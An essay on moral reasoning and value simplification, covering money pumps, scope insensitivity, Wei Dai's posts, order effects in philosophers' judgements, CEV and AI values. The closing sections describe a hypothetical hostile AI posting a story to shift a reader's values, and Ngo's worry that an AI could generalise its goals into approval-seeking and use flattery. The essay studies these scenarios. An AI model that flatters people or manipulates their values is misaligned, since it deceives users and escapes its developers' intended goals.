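The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to give anti-realists a better reason to look for general principles. He doesn't think simply liking consistency is enough, and he has doubts about a popular argument based on money pumps. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers. She can start with tea, trade three times and end up with tea again, three pence poorer. Carlsmith answers that this seldom happens in real life and that she can refuse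 to trade once she sees that she will lose money. To break the circle, she would also have to give up a real preference, which may matter more to her than a few pence.

Carlsmith thinks a better reason is that some combinations of principles are impossible to act on. Nobody can give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to friends, whether or not there are moral facts. In a second essay, he adds that looking for patterns helps people understand what they are doing and decide whether to continue. His example is a person who is horrified to hear of a dog kept in a cramped crate but feels little about a pig in the same position. She realises that her sympathy follows her culture's habits, and can then choose whether to go on living by them. If she stops eating pork because pigs suffer, he would say she cares about pigs even if she never comes to feel for them as she does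 for dogs.

This is a reason to examine intuitions, but not a reason to prefer a theory because it is short. Carlsmith warns against distorting oneself to fit a neat description. The woman can consistently adopt the rule "help my brother first, then whoever needs it most." She has to revise something only if she also believes that everyone deserves equal help from her, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't determine which of the two beliefs she should change.

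### Caring more about the many or less about the one

The same difficulty arises with an inconsistency in how people respond to numbers. Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* describes a study in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid it, from $3.78 to $15.23.

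One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird, however many birds there are. Another is that they pay for the feeling of having done their duty, which costs about the same in each case. A reader suggested that people also have limited budgets, so somebody who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000. Limited budgets may explain part of the result, but most people who can spare $80 could have offered a little more for ten times as many birds.

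Suppose someone decides that concern should be proportional to the number of birds. If she starts from $80 for 2,000 birds, each bird is worth 4 cents and she should pay $8,000 to save 200,000. If she starts from $88 for 200,000 birds, she should pay only 88 cents to save 2,000, which is equally consistent with proportional concern.

Yudkowsky recommends the first approach, with the slogan "shut up and multiply". Dai described taking the second in "Shut Up and Divide?" (2010), after wondering why other LessWrong members cared so much about Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder and whom Italy's highest court later cleared. Dai had noticed feeling only limited concern for humanity as a whole, and had concluded that it made no sense to care much about individual strangers. Dai thought both approaches had largely succeeded in changing people's emotions,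 since Yudkowsky had devoted his life to helping humanity and Dai could ignore news about Knox. Dai asked why people should base their values on their strong reaction to one person's suffering rather than their weak reaction to the suffering of millions, and raised the possibility of leaving both reactions alone.

Dai returned to the subject in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, a 2022 post about effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The post applies the argument to the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that anyone who would ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child should give money to save distant children. Someone could also become consistent by caring less about the drowning child. Dai said only that people are confused about this choice and should be uncertain, and did not recommend caring less.

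One reader replied that human sympathy evolved in groups of up to a few hundred people, so people should trust it in cases involving few people and extend it to cases involving many. Dai objected that the same groups raided their neighbours, and another reader asked why people should extend their sympathy for insiders but not their contempt for outsiders. Someone else suggested that people care most about those they know because they can see what is good about them, and that strangers must have similar qualities. Dai doubted that emotions work this way, since a father may care more about a child he has never met than about other people's children, and couples who know each other well can fall out of love.

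A more promising reply came from a reader who often lacks the desire to help strangers but wishes to have it, and who has no wish to care less. That wish gives the reader a reason to multiply that doesn't depend on the pattern. It gives no reason to people who don't share it, and some people may wish to care less, perhaps because constant worry about strangers is making them miserable.

The woman can make her judgements fit utilitarianism by treating strangers as well as she now treats her brother, or by treating him no better than strangers. She has nothing to show her which change to make, whereas the tiles showed which guess about area to correct. If she wishes she were more generous to strangers, that is a reason to keep her concern for her brother and extend it to them. If she doesn't, she can leave the conflict unresolved for now, and Dai's caution about irreversibly adopting a moral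 system is a reason to do so.

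## How people come to differ, and what that means for an AI's values

Suppose the woman became a utilitarian while her difficult brother became an egoist. Dai offers two explanations for disagreements like this. The siblings may have started with different intuitions, or held the same intuitions with different strengths, so that each theory suited one of them better. Or they may have started out alike but come across the theories in a different order. If each accepted the first theory that fitted well enough, and that theory then changed their intuitions, the other theory would no longer fit.

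The numbers here are invented, since Dai gives none. The siblings have the same intuitions about ten cases, and utilitarianism and egoism each match seven of them. Four intuitions fit both theories, such as that it isn't wrong to have a bad tooth pulled. Three fit only utilitarianism, such as that the driver should stop for the cyclist. The other three fit only egoism, such as that it isn't wrong to keep both kidneys. Each sibling will adopt any theory that matches at least six of the ten intuitions.

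The woman reads a utilitarian first. The theory matches seven of her ten intuitions, which is enough for her to adopt it and revise the other three to fit. When she reads an egoist a year later, egoism matches only the four cases on which the two theories agree, so she rejects it. Her brother reads the same books in the opposite order. He adopts egoism and then rejects utilitarianism, which now matches only four of his intuitions. Each can honestly say that their own theory fits every case and the other's fails in six. The siblings, who used to agree about all ten cases, now agree about only four.

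This happens only because they revise their intuitions before looking at the second theory. If they had compared both theories with their original intuitions, the theories would have tied. They would also have kept all their intuitions if they had insisted on eight matches.

The order of the books might not have mattered if the brother had started with different intuitions. Suppose he had sided with egoism in two of the three cases where his intuitions fit only utilitarianism. Egoism would then match nine of his intuitions and utilitarianism five, so he would become an egoist whichever book he read first.

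### Philosophers and the order of cases

An experiment gives some support to the idea that order matters, although it varied the order of cases, not theories. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. They then asked the philosophers about general principles related to the scenarios.

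One of these was the doctrine of the double effect, which says roughly that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, compares the footbridge case ("Push") with "Switch", in which you divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five. The doctrine explains why many people accept the killing in Switch but not in Push, since only Push uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. People who consider Push first are more likely to judge the two cases alike, so there is less of a difference for the doctrine to explain.

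The order of the scenarios affected all three groups' judgements about equally. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The study also included scenarios about whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, and about moral luck, the question of whether a drunk driver who kills a child has done something worse than one who gets home without hitting anybody.

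Early experiments on moral intuitions mostly used people without philosophical training, so defenders of intuition could reply that experts' judgements might be steadier, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this further in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. The order in which cases were presented influenced people's judgements just as much when they had to wait and think about the case, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues in question were no less affected.

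So the arbitrary order of questions can influence which principle a trained person accepts. But in these experiments, judgements about cases shaped the principle. Dai describes the reverse, in which a theory reshapes the judgements. The results also suggest that early influences may not be permanent. Many philosophers had known the trolley problem for years before they took part. If their first encounter with it had fixed their intuitions, the order of the survey questions should have made little difference.

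### Whether a convert can go back

Dai found it suspicious that people using the same heuristic could end up with theories as different as utilitarianism and egoism, and wanted to avoid doing anything irreversible until the cause of the disagreement was clearer. Adopting a moral system could be irreversible if it permanently changed a person's intuitions. The reader who had raised the question approved of the caution, but said they knew no one too closed-minded to undo such a change.

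Another reader thought the disagreement was smaller than it looked, because sophisticated versions of egoism and utilitarianism tend to converge. A sensible egoist doesn't prey on others, since that damages the society he lives in, and a realistic utilitarian doesn't sacrifice herself relentlessly. This may be true of everyday conduct, but it is less reassuring about choices that affect the whole future, where the egoist no longer needs his neighbours' goodwill.

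Someone else said they would want to drop a moral system if they learned that they had adopted it only because they heard of it first, and had thrown out whatever didn't fit. They would want to return to their earlier morality, which was closer to other people's. They asked Dai whether this was a strong enough force to make people's values converge.

It would work for the siblings in the example, who would return to ten shared intuitions and a tie between the theories. It wouldn't help people who disagreed to begin with. The siblings would also have to remember what they used to think, and the students in Holyoak and Simon's libel experiment sometimes misremembered their earlier opinions. The siblings would have to want to go back, too. The woman now regards her old view about kidneys as a mistake, and may see no more reason to restore it than to believe in Father Christmas again. Learning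 that she might easily have become an egoist should make her less confident, but she also believes many true things only because she happened to read them.

### Why disagreement threatens CEV

CEV would have an AI act on people's considered wishes only where they agree, so it depends on reflection preserving or creating agreement. In the ten-case example, reflection reduces agreement, so that an AI could have acted on the siblings' shared judgement in all ten cases before they read any philosophy, but in only four afterwards. If the AI predicted their considered views by simulating their reading, it would also have to choose which book each sibling read first, and that choice would determine the result.

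The comments on Dai's earlier post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), contain a partial answer. One commenter imagined a hostile AI that puts a story online to change a reader's values in its favour. If morality is whatever the reader's own reasoning leads to, it is hard to say what went wrong. The reply was that the story may have misled her about the facts. If it didn't, she can be compared with the people she would have become after hearing other arguments. If almost all of them would find her new values alien and worthless, CEV should try to prevent the change.

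This test would catch an unusual argument that leads someone to a conclusion few other arguments support. It doesn't help with the siblings, because one order of reading leads to utilitarianism and the other to egoism, and neither result is an outlier. The first commenter asked what would happen if human moral reasoning turned out to lack the coherence that the answer depended on. The other accepted that if past moral changes turned out to be a random walk, they would have to reconsider calling them progress.

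The commenter who explained simple moral systems as signalling thought Dai was worrying too much, because a system that hardly affects what people do should have little influence on the preferences CEV infers from them. Dai answered that a friendly superintelligence would work like the appetite pill on a much larger scale, letting the conscious self take complete control of a person's conduct if it chose to. Dai saw no reason for CEV to weigh a person's values by how much power each value had in 2011.

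Suppose the woman gives 2% of her salary to charity, believes she should give half, and would remove her own reluctance if she could. An AI that studied her bank statements would conclude that she is much like her brother, who gives nothing, but it would find a large difference if it considered what each would do with full control over themselves. If Dai is right, present behaviour hides much of the disagreement that CEV would have to deal with.

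Another reader objected to describing a person as a group of agents with their own values, arguing that a part of a mind is much less like an agent than the whole is, and that all of a person's mental habits influence their conscious decisions. Dai restated the point without the word "values": if the habits that make up the conscious self had the tools to overpower the rest, they would change a convert's actions a great deal. This doesn't settle whether they should get those tools, which is itself a moral question on which the siblings may disagree. Dai has since written that agreement on values seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. The breakthrough would have to show people the right way to reflect on their values, convincingly enough that everyone accepted it.

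### Could people's real values be simple?

On 27 July 2011, five months after the post on moral simplification, Dai published "What's wrong with simplicity of value?", which questions a common argument for complexity of value. In "Thou Art Godshatter", Yudkowsky had argued that evolution gave people many separate motives, so there is no reason to expect their values to be simple. Dai replied that this explains people's present motives, but not necessarily the values they would endorse after reflection. For example, a man may check his phone a hundred times a day without wanting an AI to promote phone-checking. If people would reject most of their motives on reflection, their remaining values might be simple.

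If people's considered values are as complicated as their motives, nobody can write them out by hand, and something like CEV looks necessary. If they are simple, someone might discover them within a few decades and program them directly into an AI. Dai did not recommend programming values in directly and still preferred to work on the philosophical method first, but thought that this preference needed a better argument than the one from evolution.

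One reader asked whether Dai would discard boredom, or sympathy for other conscious people, and Dai thought it possible. Boredom is an emotion, but Dai could find no clear reason to turn it into a preference about the future. Dai's dislike of a future in which everyone happily repeats the same pleasure seemed to come from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. Dai also thought that someone writing down what an AI should aim for needs a reason to include each motive, rather than a reason to leave it out.

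The reader then noticed that the result would depend on where people started. The reader would begin by strengthening their own safeguards against simplification, while Dai would begin by weakening his, and the two could end up with very different values. Dai agreed, and was puzzled that Yudkowsky did not acknowledge this when he discussed CEV.

Another reader argued that simple values are improbable. Of all the values a mind could have, only a few are simple, and human brains are full of accidental complications. Expecting such brains to have simple values is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the complications clearly don't matter, such as the tendency of some people with Tourette's syndrome to curse at random, so we need an argument that the rest do. The comparison with air also seems too strong, because air molecules move at random, while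 some people try to simplify their values and the pattern heuristic would help them succeed.

A reader also objected that even utilitarianism is not simple once somebody tries to program it. The programmer must decide whether two identical copies of a happy person count twice, what counts as a pleasure, how to compare infinitely large worlds, and whether to maximise the total or the average. Changing one answer can completely change the recommendations, and the reader said that utilitarians had made little progress on these questions in 60 years. Dai replied that utilitarians had little reason to be so precise until recently. Dai also distinguished this complexity from the kind Yudkowsky had in mind; a complete definition of pleasure might be long and still leave out friendship.

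The same reader expected many complicated values to survive reflection because the people who hold them want to keep them. Someone who loves her children doesn't want to stop loving them, so she will resist arguments that would make her stop. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone's values would become simple, but a weaker one for somebody who already wants simple values, since she will want to keep that preference too.

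Dai's two posts are hard to combine. In the February post, he considers it bad news when a theory overwrites a person's intuitions. But if the values she endorses on reflection are her real ones, the simple values that replaced her intuitions may be exactly what an AI should act on for her. Reflection could, however, leave the woman and her brother with different simple values, and an AI programmed with hers would fail him.

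In the 2010 post, Dai had suggested another way a simple goal might be good enough. Dai imagined an alien with the usual human values plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien would live much like a human until a superintelligence made its wish achievable. Then its complicated values would produce a very simple universe. Humans may be a little like this, because many of the things they value, such as friendship, stop benefiting much from extra resources.

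Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future gets up to 100 points for friendship and one point for every billion happy people. If there is room for a million billion happy people, they add a million points, and an AI that ignored friendship would lose only about 0.01% of the total. But this assumes that the two scores are added together. If happy lives without friendship are worth nothing, the scores must be multiplied instead, and ignoring friendship reduces the total to zero. Dai stated the additive assumption, and hesitated to publish the post in case people used it to justify their favourite great moral principle.

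### AI systems that simplify their own values

Later writers have asked whether an AI might simplify its own values. In "Value systematization" (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. One of his examples in humans is utilitarianism. He worried that an AI could do the same with the goals it learns in training and arrive at a goal its developers never intended. For example, an AI trained to be polite, answer questions and avoid upsetting people might conclude that all three are ways to win approval, and then use flattery to get it. This resembles the pattern heuristic, except that it's possible nobody would notice which of the earlier values had been lost.

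In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to settle on a single moral theory. Claude is supposed to remain uncertain between ethical views and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, much as Rawls recommended. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, it should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Someone following the pattern heuristic would conclude instead that the intuition was wrong. Anthropic's instruction would stop Claude from acting on some bad theories, but would also make it slow to act on a correct theory that most people still rejected, as most people in some societies once rejected the case against slavery.
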